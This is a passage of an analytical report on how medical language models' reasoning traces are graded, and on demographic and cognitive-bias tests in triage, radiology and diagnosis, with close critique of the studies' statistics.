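So at least a third of this model's correct answers followed a description that the judge considered false. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 6% for Gemini-3-Flash, the most accurate of the 11 models tested. Some of these errors probably didn't affect the answer. For example, a model can describe the left lung wrongly and still correctly answer a question about the right one.

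Averaged over the models and the four sets of questions, the judge found hallucinations in about 50% of the visual parts, 25% of the knowledge parts and 10% of the reasoning parts. Yang, Yuan and colleagues conclude that reasoning is not the main bottleneck, but the three rates were measured under different conditions. To stop early errors from spreading, the team gave each model the reference description before judging its knowledge, and both the reference description and the reference knowledge before judging its reasoning. In the paper's example, the model is told that fluid looks bright on a brain scan, and that fluid is bright on a T2-weighted MRI and dark on a T1-weighted one, which leaves it very little to reason about.

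This may partly explain why Kim and colleagues' physicians, who judged outputs without correcting the earlier steps first, blamed most hallucinations on faulty reasoning.

The most useful part of the trace to replace depended on the dataset. On VQA-RAD, the reference description raised accuracy by an average of 15.5 points and the reference knowledge by 4.6. On MedXpertQA, whose expert-level questions are much harder, the description raised it by 13.8 points and the knowledge by 33.4. The reference description corrected 42% of the wrong answers on MedXpertQA but made 22% of the correct ones wrong. A few answers would have changed anyway because the models generated text with some randomness.

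Training on good traces seems to make the steps better, though by an uncertain amount. Yang, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a 9-billion-parameter model, one on answers alone and one on answers with full traces. On PathVQA, a set of pathology questions, the version trained with full traces was more accurate (78.8% against 73.6%) and had fewer visual hallucinations (27.6% against 32.8%). Since the same Qwen model wrote both the training traces and the references for the test, some of the drop in hallucinations may come from learning to describe images the way that model does.

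### Fewer faults per sentence, more per question

*AnesSuite* (2025), a collection of tests and training data for anaesthesia, grades steps without a reference. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each sentence of reasoning on 50 difficult questions and looked for four kinds of fault:

- a non-sequitur, where the conclusion doesn't follow from the premise;
- a causal reversal, which mixes up cause and effect;
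- an over-extrapolation, which jumps to a definite conclusion without enough support;
- a medical contraindication, where the sentence recommends a treatment that its own premise rules out.

The non-sequitur was the commonest fault in every model, at 11% to 21% of reasoning sentences, followed by over-extrapolation at 4% to 7%. The suite's developers also trained their own reasoning models, called Morpheus, from Qwen2.5. Morpheus had a smaller share of faulty sentences than the ordinary Qwen2.5 model at every size, which the developers take as evidence of sounder and safer reasoning. But it also wrote four to five times as many sentences. Dividing the counts by the 50 questions gives a less favourable picture:

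| Parameters | Faulty share of sentences, Qwen2.5 → Morpheus | Faulty sentences per question, Qwen2.5 → Morpheus |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31% → 24% | 1.6 → 5.9 |
| 14 billion | 23% → 19% | 1.5 → 5.1 |
| 32 billion | 22% → 16% | 1.3 → 4.6 |

A clinician who read Morpheus's whole output would find more than three times as many faulty steps. Contraindicated treatments also rose, from 8 to 12 in the smallest pair and from 6 to 14 in the largest. Morpheus still answered more of the difficult English questions correctly, 54% against 44% at the largest size, so many of its faulty steps must have been harmless or corrected by later steps.

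These counts are hard to interpret because the judge is instructed to assess the logical link within a single sentence and not to verify isolated facts. The instructions include "Because the patient is allergic to penicillin, we should prescribe amoxicillin" as an example of a fault. If a model noted the allergy in one sentence and prescribed amoxicillin in the next, the judge could miss the contradiction because neither sentence would contain it. The judge could also mistake a sentence for a non-sequitur if its justification came two lines earlier. *AnesSuite* does not report how often these labels agree with a physician's.

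### Steps that are missing

A trace can also fail because of what it leaves out. In *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?*, Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau (2026) compare a physician's written reasoning with that of Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model, on the case of a 22-year-old man whose lips and tongue have swollen after a football hit him in the face. He has had similar symptoms before, and has no rash and normal blood pressure.

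The physician reasons that repeated swelling after minor injury suggests hereditary angioedema, a shortage of a protein that restrains swelling, and chooses fresh frozen plasma, which supplies the protein. Epinephrine is the treatment for a severe allergic reaction and does little for this kind of swelling. Llama also identifies angioedema but chooses epinephrine on the grounds that it can reduce the swelling quickly. Its steps include the statement that plasma may help in the hereditary form, but not the inference from the earlier episodes that this patient probably has that form. A grader who checked each statement separately might find few errors, even though the inference that decides the treatment is missing.

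This is a single example, chosen to illustrate a failure. The study's main results, which cover 77 models, are scores for answers, not steps. *Quantifying the reasoning abilities of LLMs on clinical cases* (Qiu et al., 2025) measures omissions more systematically. It introduces MedR-Bench, a benchmark built from 1,453 patient cases in published reports, and uses an automated grader to score the models' reasoning. Factuality is the share of a model's steps that are correct, and completeness is the share of the reference's steps that the model covers. The reasoning models scored above 90% on factuality but often missed critical steps. Merenda and colleagues note that these omissions occurred in complex tasks such as planning treatment.

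Factuality and completeness can differ on the same case. If a physician's reasoning has five steps and a model writes only four of them, all correctly, its factuality is 100% and its completeness is 80%. Whether the trace is good depends on which step is missing. For the man with the swollen tongue, the most important step would be the one that links his history to the hereditary disease.

### What readers make of the steps

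Hospitals would show clinicians a trace to help them catch errors, but a convincing trace could make errors harder to catch. R1's seven errors illustrate both possibilities. In the case of the vomiting baby, the answer alone would mislead a doctor, but the trace contains the correct option, and Moëll and colleagues cite this as a reason to show the trace with the answer. In most of the other cases, the trace would have given the doctor a correct diagnosis followed by an argument for the wrong treatment.

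Readers' ability to tell the difference depends partly on their training. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate replies to 30 medical questions from an online forum. Three commercial models answered each question, and the raters didn't know which model had written which reply. The physicians scored medical accuracy, logical consistency, completeness, urgency and potential harm. The lay readers scored how trustworthy, understandable and useful for action each reply was. Trustworthiness here is close to plausibility. The paper also includes experiments that alter the question.

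Afolabi and colleagues describe the physicians' ratings as measures of faithfulness, but by this report's definitions they measure medical quality. Both groups also read concise answers, not full traces. The physicians had to flag "silent error corrections", which are mistakes that a model fixes without acknowledging them. These would be very hard to spot without the full trace.

Moëll and colleagues cite a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), which found that access to GPT-4 didn't improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources. This gives reason for caution about displayed explanations, but the physicians could ask GPT-4 whatever they liked, so the trial doesn't separate the effect of its explanations from the effect of its answers.

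*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested a model's predictions with and without explanations, though it used an image model rather than a language model. The study showed 457 clinicians vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, and their diagnoses were 73% accurate without help. A reasonably accurate model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when it also highlighted the regions of the chest X-ray behind its prediction. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them. Chance could explain the difference between those two drops, so the explanations gave clinicians little protection from bad advice.

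Highlighted regions are a much cruder explanation than a written argument, which can include claims a doctor can check against the patient, such as "the left calf is swollen." Written steps might therefore expose more errors, or they might persuade more doctors to accept them. Researchers could find out by showing clinicians the same recommendations with and without the trace, and counting separately how often they reject wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. If the trace only made doctors more suspicious of everything, they would reject more of both.

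Grading every step accurately would not show a clinician whether the model had used those steps. In the case of the vomiting baby, R1's trace reached one option and the model output another, so the steps evidently didn't determine the answer. The grader could see this only because the two options differed. In the run that followed the referral letter, the trace and the answer matched, so the grader couldn't tell whether the model had used the steps.

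## Changing the patient's sex or race

Demographic bias is hard to detect by grading one reply because it is a difference between two. In 2023, *AI chatbots not yet ready for clinical use* described a counterfactual test that changed only the patient's race, from white to Black, in a case of chest pain that needed a painkiller. ChatGPT and another language model, Foresight, both offered the Black patient a weaker drug, although nothing about chest pain justifies the difference.

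Other changes are justified. Suppose the swap alters the same patient's sex instead, and the laboratory reports a troponin of 20 ng/L. Troponin is a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, and one widely used test puts the upper limit of normal at about 16 ng/L for women and 34 ng/L for men. A model that calls the result high for the woman and normal for the man is correct in both cases.

Ancestry can matter too. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a patient's African descent as a reason to suspect a particular kidney disease. The inference was clinically appropriate, but the model lost points for bias because a perfect score required complete neutrality. A fair swap test therefore needs either a question whose answer should not depend on sex or race, or a clinician to judge which differences are justified.

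The largest swap test so far is *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar et al., 2025), in *Nature Medicine*. As *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarizes it, nine models answered questions about 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 sociodemographic versions. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ than for the reference group. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. All nine models showed these patterns, and neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences.

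The GPT-5 follow-up, which also tested fabricated details, found no improvement over GPT-4o. Omar and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency vignettes with the same 32 labels, plus a version with no label, and asked about triage, further tests, treatment and mental health assessment. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in 100% of cases, while GPT-4o recommended it in 41–73% of cases for comparable groups. Because GPT-5 recommended screening for these labels whatever the patient's complaint, the recommendation can hardly have been a clinical judgement. The thinking setting is unknown, so the role of intermediate steps is unclear, as it was for the fabricated details.

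Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, obtained a more favourable result for reasoning models. They tested eight models in nine areas of use. The reasoning models were fairer than the others in medical decision support but less fair in education. This comparison is also between different models.

### Twelve versions of each triage record

*Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a matched comparison. In triage, a nurse gives each arriving patient a level from 1 (needs immediate treatment) to 5 (not urgent). Lee and colleagues used emergency records with vital signs, a pain score and the main complaint from the public sample of MIMIC-IV-ED. They made 12 versions of each record by combining two sexes with six racial groups, and asked seven models for a triage level. They tested four of the models with both a plain prompt and a CoT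 prompt.

They argue that sex and race shouldn't affect priority in triage. This is mostly right, with exceptions such as a possible ectopic pregnancy. The gaps below are differences in average triage level. A positive sex gap means that the model treated women as more urgent:

| Model | Sex gap, plain → CoT | Largest gap between two of the 12 groups, plain → CoT | Significant by sex | Significant by race |
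|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.11 → 0.00 | 0.66 → 0.22 | Yes → no | Yes → yes |
| GPT-4o | −0.05 → 0.01 | 0.30 → 0.21 | No → no | Yes → yes |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.16 → 0.08 | 0.63 → 0.23 | Yes → yes | Yes → no |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.27 → 0.03 | 0.57 → 0.14 | Yes → no | Yes → no |
| Llama 3.1 70B, plain only | −0.01 | 0.06 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, plain only | −0.01 | 0.08 | No | No |
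| o3-mini, low effort | 0.00 | 0.07 | No | No |

With the plain prompt, GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and white men 3.05. This is the reverse of the disparities researchers usually find in healthcare. Lee and colleagues suspect the reversal comes from the training developers add to make models behave acceptably, but they didn't test this.

The CoT prompt narrowed the largest gap in all four models, and in Claude 3 Sonnet it removed the significant differences by both sex and race. Lee and colleagues infer that explicit reasoning lets a model ignore irrelevant attributes. They also point to o3-mini, the only reasoning model in the test, which showed no significant differences. But Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well without a CoT prompt, and Llama's gaps were just as small, so a model can treat the groups evenly without writing steps.

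The comparison between prompts is not well matched, because four models' averages seem to cover fewer records with the plain prompt than with CoT. Lee and colleagues don't state how many records the swap test used, but the number can be estimated from the printed averages. Triage levels are whole numbers, so an average over 42 records must be a multiple of 1/42, and all 12 of Claude 3 Sonnet's plain-prompt averages fit that number. By the same arithmetic, the four models' averages cover 42 to 65 records with the plain prompt and 118 to 171 with CoT. The other three models' averages fit about 190 records. The analysis may have dropped records for which a model gave an unreadable reply.

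If so, the two prompts were tested on different sets of patients, and part of the narrowing could come from the added records. Clear emergencies among them, for example, would leave little room for bias. But a larger sample makes a real gap easier to detect, so a shortage of records can't explain why significant differences disappeared with CoT.

### Why a non-significant gap doesn't prove equality

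A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. If that probability is above 5%, researchers usually call the gap non-significant. This can happen because there is no bias, or because the test was too small to detect a bias that exists.

Suppose a model rates one woman in 20 as less urgent than an identical man and rates the rest the same as men. In 40 pairs of records that differ only in the patient's sex, it would rate the woman lower in about two. If two pairs differed by chance, both differences would go in the same direction half the time, so the result would be far from statistically significant. But in an emergency department that sees 25,000 women a year, the same model would give 1,250 of them too low a priority.

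In Lee and colleagues' table, statistical significance is a poor guide to the size of a difference. Llama's racial differences were significant, though no two groups were more than 0.06 levels apart. Claude 3 Sonnet's largest gap with CoT was 0.14 levels, but its differences were not significant. This can happen when small shifts nearly always go in the same direction and larger ones are irregular.

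Because they ran many tests, Lee and colleagues multiplied most p-values by ten to limit false positives. Claude 3 Sonnet's corrected p-value for race with CoT was 0.247, so the original value was about 0.025, which would be significant in a single test. The result therefore doesn't show that its racial differences vanished. The result for o3-mini is clearer, since its p-values were 0.73 for sex and 0.82 for race without any correction.

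When Lee and colleagues tested sex and race together, GPT-4o's differences between groups were not significant with the plain prompt (p = 0.52) but were significant with CoT (p = 0.01). The bigger sample is a more likely explanation than increased bias, because the largest gap narrowed from 0.30 to 0.21.

To show that a model treats groups equally, researchers would have to set the largest acceptable gap beforehand, such as 0.05 levels, and show that the whole confidence interval lies within it. They should also count how many individual patients change level, because a model that rates some women too high and an equal number too low has an average gap of zero even though the swap changes their care.

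### Agreement with nurses and experts

Lee and colleagues also checked how well GPT-4o's triage levels matched human ones. They used quadratically weighted kappa, which penalizes a two-level disagreement four times as much as a one-level disagreement. On 1,000 MIMIC records, agreement with the nurses fell from 0.562 with the plain prompt to 0.386 with CoT, and the share of exact matches fell from 56.8% to 51.0%.

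A hospital might reasonably refuse that trade. A model can easily reduce demographic bias by ignoring useful information, and one that assigned level 3 to everyone would show no bias at all. But the loss was much smaller on the other two datasets:

| Dataset | Source of the correct levels | Weighted kappa, plain → CoT | Exact matches, plain → CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | Nurse's first assessment | 0.562 → 0.386 | 56.8% → 51.0% |
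| Korean hospital records | Three experts in hindsight | 0.599 → 0.598 | 52.0% → 52.2% |
| Triage handbook cases | Written to illustrate each level | 0.923 → 0.909 | 78.7% → 80.9% |

Lee and colleagues suggest that faulty MIMIC levels may partly explain the drop, because nurses make mistakes under pressure. But if CoT corrected those mistakes, it should have clearly improved agreement with the Korean experts, and it didn't. Their other explanation seems at least as likely. MIMIC records contain less clinical information than the other two datasets, so a model that writes steps has more gaps to fill with assumptions.

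Adding examples removed most of the problem. When the prompt included 40 solved cases, agreement on MIMIC was 0.546 without CoT and 0.550 with it. The best method, which scored 0.654, was to show GPT-4o the 40 most similar earlier patients without asking for steps. Adding CoT lowered that score to 0.601. Lee and colleagues didn't run the demographic swap with examples in the prompt, so the study doesn't show whether the most accurate method is also fair.

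The reasoning model o3-mini agreed with the nurses slightly less than GPT-4o did with CoT (0.366 against 0.386). But it did better than GPT-4o on the Korean records when neither had examples or a CoT prompt (0.645 against 0.599), so its even treatment of the groups doesn't seem to come from poor triage overall.

### Ten, four and zero differences in radiology

In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing a patient's sex or race makes a model's diagnosis less accurate. They took 286 quiz cases from the journal *Radiology*, leaving out diseases that mostly affect one sex, and wrote eight versions of each case, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash diagnosed every version three times from a written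 description of the images and three times from the images themselves.

The team compared three prompts. A basic prompt asked for the most probable diagnosis, a self-consistency prompt told the model to repeat the process ten times and reconcile the results, and a CoT prompt told it to think step by step. There were ten significant differences in accuracy between groups with the basic prompt, four with self-consistency and none with CoT. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the prompts, so there was no sign of the drop in accuracy that Lee and colleagues found on MIMIC.

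Chance could have produced most or all of the differences behind these counts, so they are weaker evidence for CoT than they appear. The study made 288 comparisons between groups and did not correct for their number. With a 5% threshold, about 14 would be significant even if sex and race had no effect, and the study found 14. Horiuchi and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated the bias, and explain that they wanted an exploratory study to miss as little as possible.

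The uneven split between the prompts could reflect a real difference, but it could also be chance. Each prompt had 96 comparisons, which should produce about five false positives even if the model has no bias. If the comparisons were independent, an unbiased model would have none less than 1% of the time, so removing bias alone wouldn't explain CoT's zero. But the comparisons aren't independent. If a model does badly on Black patients by chance, they may score significantly lower than all three other groups. False positives therefore tend to cluster, and a prompt can easily have many or none.

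The individual results don't show a clear change. With the basic prompt, GPT-5 diagnosed 48.4% of the Black women and 51.0% of the white women correctly from images, a difference that was just significant (p = 0.0496). With CoT, the figures were 49.0% and 50.1%. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct diagnosis in the two groups, moved from 0.90 to 0.95. Its confidence interval with CoT runs from 0.86 to 1.06, which includes the earlier 0.90. The gap was significant only with the basic prompt, but that doesn't make the change in the gap significant. Horiuchi and colleagues tested whether accuracy changed with the prompt, but not whether the gaps did.

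GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also reason by default when developers call them directly, so both probably produced a reasoning trace even with the basic prompt. These two models accounted for seven of the ten differences found with that prompt. If those differences were real, built-in reasoning did not prevent them.

### Inventing a typical patient

Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, gave models no patient at all. They asked o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 to write vignettes about 18 medical conditions in the United States, using ten prompts and running each 100 times per condition, which produced 36,000 vignettes. They then compared the invented patients' race and gender with published statistics. A condition counted as misrepresented if the share of any group was off by more than 20 percentage points:

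| Model | Conditions with race misrepresented | Conditions with gender misrepresented | Median excess of Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (earlier study) | 12 of 18 (67%) | 12 of 18 (67%) | 15 points |
| o3-mini | 14 of 18 (78%) | 10 of 18 (56%) | 44 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 of 18 (89%) | 12 of 18 (67%) | 31 points |

The table clearly shows that the reasoning models didn't solve the problem, but it is weaker evidence that they made it worse. The GPT-4 figures come from an earlier study by Zack and colleagues, whose prompts did not specify a US population. o3-mini misrepresented race in only two more conditions than GPT-4, and gender in two fewer. The excess of Black patients increased a lot, but the three models differ in much more than their use of intermediate steps.

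R1's traces suggest how intermediate steps might increase stereotyping. In a sample of 20 traces, Docking and colleagues found that R1 chose a patient's demographics based on the disease being "more prevalent in" some group, without using any figures. If 60% of people with a disease are women and a model always writes about the most typical patient, all its vignettes will describe women. It would overrepresent women by 40 percentage points despite correctly identifying the more affected sex. Reasoning about prevalence before each vignette could strengthen this tendency, although 20 traces can't establish that it does.

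Inventing a patient with a given disease is a different task from choosing a diagnosis or treatment for a patient whose details and findings are given. A model that nearly always describes sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in Black patients might still recognize it in a white patient whose biopsy shows it. If that patient had only a cough and an inconclusive X-ray, the same association could delay the diagnosis. Docking and colleagues didn't test this, so their results don't contradict Lee and colleagues'.

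A model's bias on one task also poorly predicts its bias on the other. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models on inventing cases and on decisions about care, and found that the type and amount of bias varied with the task. Qwen was less likely than Baichuan to underrepresent ethnic minorities when inventing cases, but when deciding on care, it suggested that women needed less pain medication.

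The vignettes are the relevant test for a medical school that uses a model to write teaching cases. If every sarcoidosis patient that students read about is Black, they may be slow to suspect the disease in anyone else. The school could avoid much of this problem by choosing each patient's race and sex from published statistics and asking the model to write the rest.

### Changes that a rerun might also produce

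A model can give different replies to the same case. A difference after changing the patient's sex or race is therefore evidence of bias only if it exceeds the difference between two runs of the unchanged case. Two recent studies of sex and gender lack this control.

In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 vignettes in which the patient's sex should not affect the initial diagnosis. They first left out the patient's sex and told four models to choose it. All four labelled every psychiatry patient as female and every urology patient as male. When the prompt allowed the models to abstain, GPT-4o-mini always did, while DeepSeek's model abstained in 58% of cases at a medium level of randomness.

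The team then stated the patient's sex and asked for the five most likely diagnoses, combining ten runs into one list for each version. At the medium level of randomness, the male and female lists differed by at least one diagnosis in 58% to 78% of the vignettes, depending on the model. But a typical pair of lists probably differed by only about one diagnosis. The average overlap (the number of diagnoses on both lists divided by the number on either) was between 0.66 and 0.78, and two lists that share four of their five diagnoses have an overlap of 4/6, or 0.67.

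Random variation must explain some of that. When the team raised the randomness setting from 0.2 to 1.0, GPT-4o-mini's overlap fell from 0.76 to 0.50, even though both settings compared male with female patients. Comparing two lists for the same male patient would have shown how much overlap to expect without any bias. The study also didn't compare answers with and without intermediate steps, so it doesn't show whether the steps would help.

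In *MEDEQUALQA*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared written reasoning instead of lists. They rewrote 2,000 medical exam questions with "he", "she" or "they" for the patient, and made versions that each left out one important finding. This produced about 23,000 items for each set of pronouns. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, wrote out its reasoning for each item, and a program scored how close in meaning the reasoning was for matching items with different pronouns. The average score was about 0.85, where 1 means the same meaning, and 5% of pairs scored below roughly 0.73.

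The researchers read 200 pairs near that lower limit for each comparison. Most often, the reasoning differed in which finding it emphasized or in the order of its arguments. In one case, about a retired shipbuilder with scarred lungs, GPT-4.1 attributed the scarring to asbestos when the text used the original pronouns, but to radiation treatment for an earlier cancer when it used "they".

Ghosh and colleagues emphasize that reasoning can shift even when the diagnosis stays the same. However, GPT-4.1's final answer changed in three of their four printed examples, and in those three the pronouns may not have been the only difference. In the shipbuilder's case, GPT-4.1 relies in one trace on calcified plaques around the lungs, a classic sign of asbestos exposure, but never lists them among the findings in the other. In the case of a child with a cough, it describes the chest X-ray in detail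 in one trace and writes in the other that the X-ray is "not shown". The program may have paired versions with different findings removed. Without a check for this, and without reruns using the same pronouns, it's impossible to tell from the study how much of the variation the pronouns caused.

A clinician also can't find demographic bias just by looking for mentions of race or sex in a trace. *Robust or Suggestible?* tested predictions of drug side effects for patients who differed in attributes such as education and housing. In some wrong predictions, the trace explicitly mentioned these attributes, while in others the prediction was inconsistent between patients but the trace never mentioned the attribute. A search for "homeless" would find the first kind of error and miss the second, unless the researchers already knew its cause, as they do with models deliberately trained to be biased.

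## Cases written to provoke errors of judgement

A test for cognitive bias usually keeps the patient the same, unlike a demographic swap, and adds a cue that often misleads physicians but shouldn't change the answer. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* gives an example of anchoring in which a patient with known epilepsy collapses and the electrocardiogram shows complete heart block. The heart block points to a cardiac cause, but a model anchored on the epilepsy answers "seizure".

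Researchers can compare a model's answers with and without the cue, or just count its correct answers. The comparison is better evidence of bias, because a model that lacked knowledge of how complete heart block affects patients might also answer "seizure".

### Seven sentences that name a wrong answer

Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, built a test of this kind called BiasMedQA. They took 1,273 MedQA questions and added one sentence to each, in seven versions. In every version, the sentence names a wrong option, shown here as X:

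| Bias | Content of the added sentence |
|---|---|
| Self-diagnosis | The patient is convinced that medical sources point to X |
| Recency | You recently diagnosed a similar patient with X |
| Confirmation | You were confident earlier that the answer was X |
| Frequency | Doctors most often diagnose such cases as X |
| Cultural | People of the patient's background often treat X with herbal remedies |
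| Status quo | Your hospital has used X for ten years |
| False consensus | You believe that most colleagues would choose X |

All six models in the original study lost accuracy when a cue was added to the questions. GPT-4 scored 72.7% without a cue and lost about five points on average with one. The false-consensus sentence lowered its score by 14 points, while the confirmation sentence had almost no effect. None of the six was a reasoning model, and they had to answer with a single letter.

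In a clinic, some of these sentences would be real evidence. If doctors do diagnose most such cases as X, then X is more likely, and a model can reasonably take that into account. It makes a mistake when it lets the sentence outweigh findings that rule X out. A model that doesn't know the answer can't rely on such findings, so BiasMedQA probably measures ignorance as well as bias. Schmidgall and colleagues warn that their cues are simplistic, and they expect models to do worse with the subtler biases of real practice.

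*LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* (2025) used BiasMedQA to test Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B alongside a reasoning version of each. Reasoning multiplied the odds of a correct answer (the number of right answers for every wrong one) by 4.0 for Llama and by 3.6 for Qwen3. Either increase would raise a score of 75% (odds of 3) to about 92%.

However, reasoning did not consistently prevent bias in either model. It made Llama more susceptible to several biases, including frequency bias (odds ratio 0.6) and recency bias (0.5).

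### More accurate but more easily misled

These two results are compatible, because a model can be more accurate overall and still lose more when someone adds a cue. The 0.5 for recency most likely means that the cue cut the reasoning version's odds to half of what they would have been if it had harmed both versions equally. Suppose the ordinary model scores 75% without a cue, and the cue halves its odds from 3 to 1.5. If reasoning multiplies the odds without a cue by 4, the results are:

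| Model and effect of the cue | Without cue | With cue | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, odds halved | 75.0% | 60.0% | 15.0 |
| Reasoning, odds also halved | 92.3% | 85.7% | 6.6 |
| Reasoning, odds halved and multiplied by 0.6 | 92.3% | 78.3% | 14.0 |
| Reasoning, odds halved and multiplied by 0.5 | 92.3% | 75.0% | 17.3 |

With the recency figure of 0.5, the reasoning model loses more points than the ordinary one but still answers more of the misleading questions correctly (75% compared with 60%). With the frequency figure of 0.6, the reasoning model is more susceptible by the odds ratio, although it loses one point less. A hospital choosing between these two models should choose the reasoning one in every row. The study's title is fair if "protect" means reducing the effect of the cue, but the results don't suggest that the reasoning versions give worse answers than the ordinary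 ones on misleading questions.

Mekky and colleagues also ran BiasMedQA as part of their fairness tests, and the comparison between models again depends on whether losses are measured in points or odds. The reasoning model o4-mini scored 92.5% without a cue and lost an average of 1.9 points with one. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, scored 77.5% and lost 14.4, while a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 48.0% and lost 5.5. The Llama model lost almost three times as many points as o4-mini, but the cues cut both models' odds of a correct answer by roughly a fifth. DeepSeek-V3 lost half of its odds, so it was the most susceptible of the three on either scale, despite being far more accurate than Llama.

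### Warnings and solved examples

The 2025 study also compared two changes to the prompt meant to reduce bias: an instruction to actively avoid cognitive bias, and sample cases in which someone had given the biased answer. The instruction cut the odds of a biased response by 40% in both model families. The sample cases cut them by 90% for Llama and 75% for Qwen3. If a model gave the biased answer to 20% of questions, the instruction would reduce that to about 13%, and the sample cases to about 2% for Llama or 6% for Qwen3.

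The examples may have worked so well partly because they reveal that BiasMedQA's added sentence always names a wrong option. A model could learn from a few examples to reject whatever option the sentence names. Consistent with this, GPT-4 in the original study averaged 75.2% on the misleading questions when shown examples of both a wrong and a right answer, compared with 72.7% on the unaltered questions. But the examples might also have helped GPT-4 more generally. Adding sentences that name the correct option would distinguish these explanations, because a model that had only learned to reject the named option would then do worse.

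Examples don't help every model. Llama 2 lost about four points when given them, and Schmidgall and colleagues suggest that the longer prompt was more than the model could handle. The plain warning raised the average scores of five of the six models by 3.5 to 6.5 points.

### Ten scenarios without a correct answer

Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, used vignettes for ten biases and found that models' biases could be larger than those of practising clinicians. *Artificial intelligence chain-of-thought reasoning in nuanced medical scenarios* describes a similar test of reasoning models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google, also with ten scenarios. Many medical decisions don't have one right answer, so the researchers measured bias as the difference between responses to two versions of a case instead of counting errors. For a framing effect, for example,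 one version might say that 90% of patients survive an operation and the other that 10% die. The researchers also compared the models with 2,507 physicians.

One model mitigated six of the ten biases. Four persisted across the models:

- the post hoc fallacy, which treats an earlier event as the cause of a later one;
- the decoy effect, in which an inferior third option makes one of the other two look better;
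- Occam's razor, a preference for one diagnosis even when the patient may have two;
- hindsight bias, which makes an outcome seem more predictable than it was.

The model that mitigated six biases also gave nearly the same answer every time, which the researchers call intransigence. They measured it with Shannon entropy. If a model gives answer $i$ in a share $p_i$ of its runs, the entropy in bits is

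$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i.$$

$H$ is 1 when half of the answers recommend surgery and half advise against it, 0.97 when the split is 60 to 40, 0.29 when it is 95 to 5, and 0 when all the answers are the same.

A model that recommends surgery in every run of both versions shows no framing effect, whether or not it weighed the case well. But low entropy doesn't rule out a framing effect. A model that always recommends surgery when told that 90% of patients survive, and never when told that 10% die, has zero entropy on each version and the largest possible framing effect.

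A model should usually give the same recommendation for the same patient, but consistency is a problem if the model also ignores facts that should matter, such as the patient's fear of surgery. To test for this, researchers would need to change a relevant fact and check whether the recommendation changes. Entropy is also hard to compare between models and physicians, because the 2,507 physicians differ in training and experience, while repeated runs of one model are more like asking the same physician repeatedly.

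The models' answers differed significantly from the physicians' in all ten scenarios. This isn't necessarily a failure, because the scenarios were chosen because physicians themselves show bias in them.

### Familiar patterns that don't fit

The most favourable results for reasoning models come from a test called mARC. Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, used its 100 multiple-choice questions to test for the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar pattern keeps people from seeing a better solution. In one question, a patient with anencephaly, a condition the question treats as having no brain, takes a blood thinner and has become less alert. Doctors learn to suspect a brain bleed when someone on blood thinners becomes drowsy, and to order a CT scan of the head. Two facts rule that out here:

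$$\text{bleed}\rightarrow\text{brain},\qquad \text{anencephaly}\rightarrow\text{no brain}$$

This patient can't have a brain bleed, because a bleed requires a brain and the patient has none. Something else must explain the drowsiness, so the correct option is to obtain more clinical information. Written steps should help with this kind of question, since the model avoids the error once it writes those two facts next to each other.

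The example works better as a logic problem than as a medical case. Most babies with anencephaly do have a brainstem, and very few survive beyond the first days, so a doctor might reasonably suspect a mistake in such a record. Shidara and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet formally established that the questions measure the Einstellung effect.

The best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, averaged 0.75 over 15 runs. Five physicians averaged 0.66 (confidence interval 0.55 to 0.75). The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the study supports the claim that the best models match physicians on these questions, but not that they exceed them.

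Shidara and colleagues also looked at the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong. The five leading models answered 55% to 70% of these correctly with high confidence, which the researchers take as a sign that the models may be less susceptible than people. But these questions were chosen because physicians failed them, so any test-taker who makes somewhat different mistakes will beat the physicians on them. Claude was reliably right on 55% and reliably wrong on 25%, so the questions seem to have been harder than average for Claude too. A fair comparison would also look at how physicians do on the questions that Claude got wrong.

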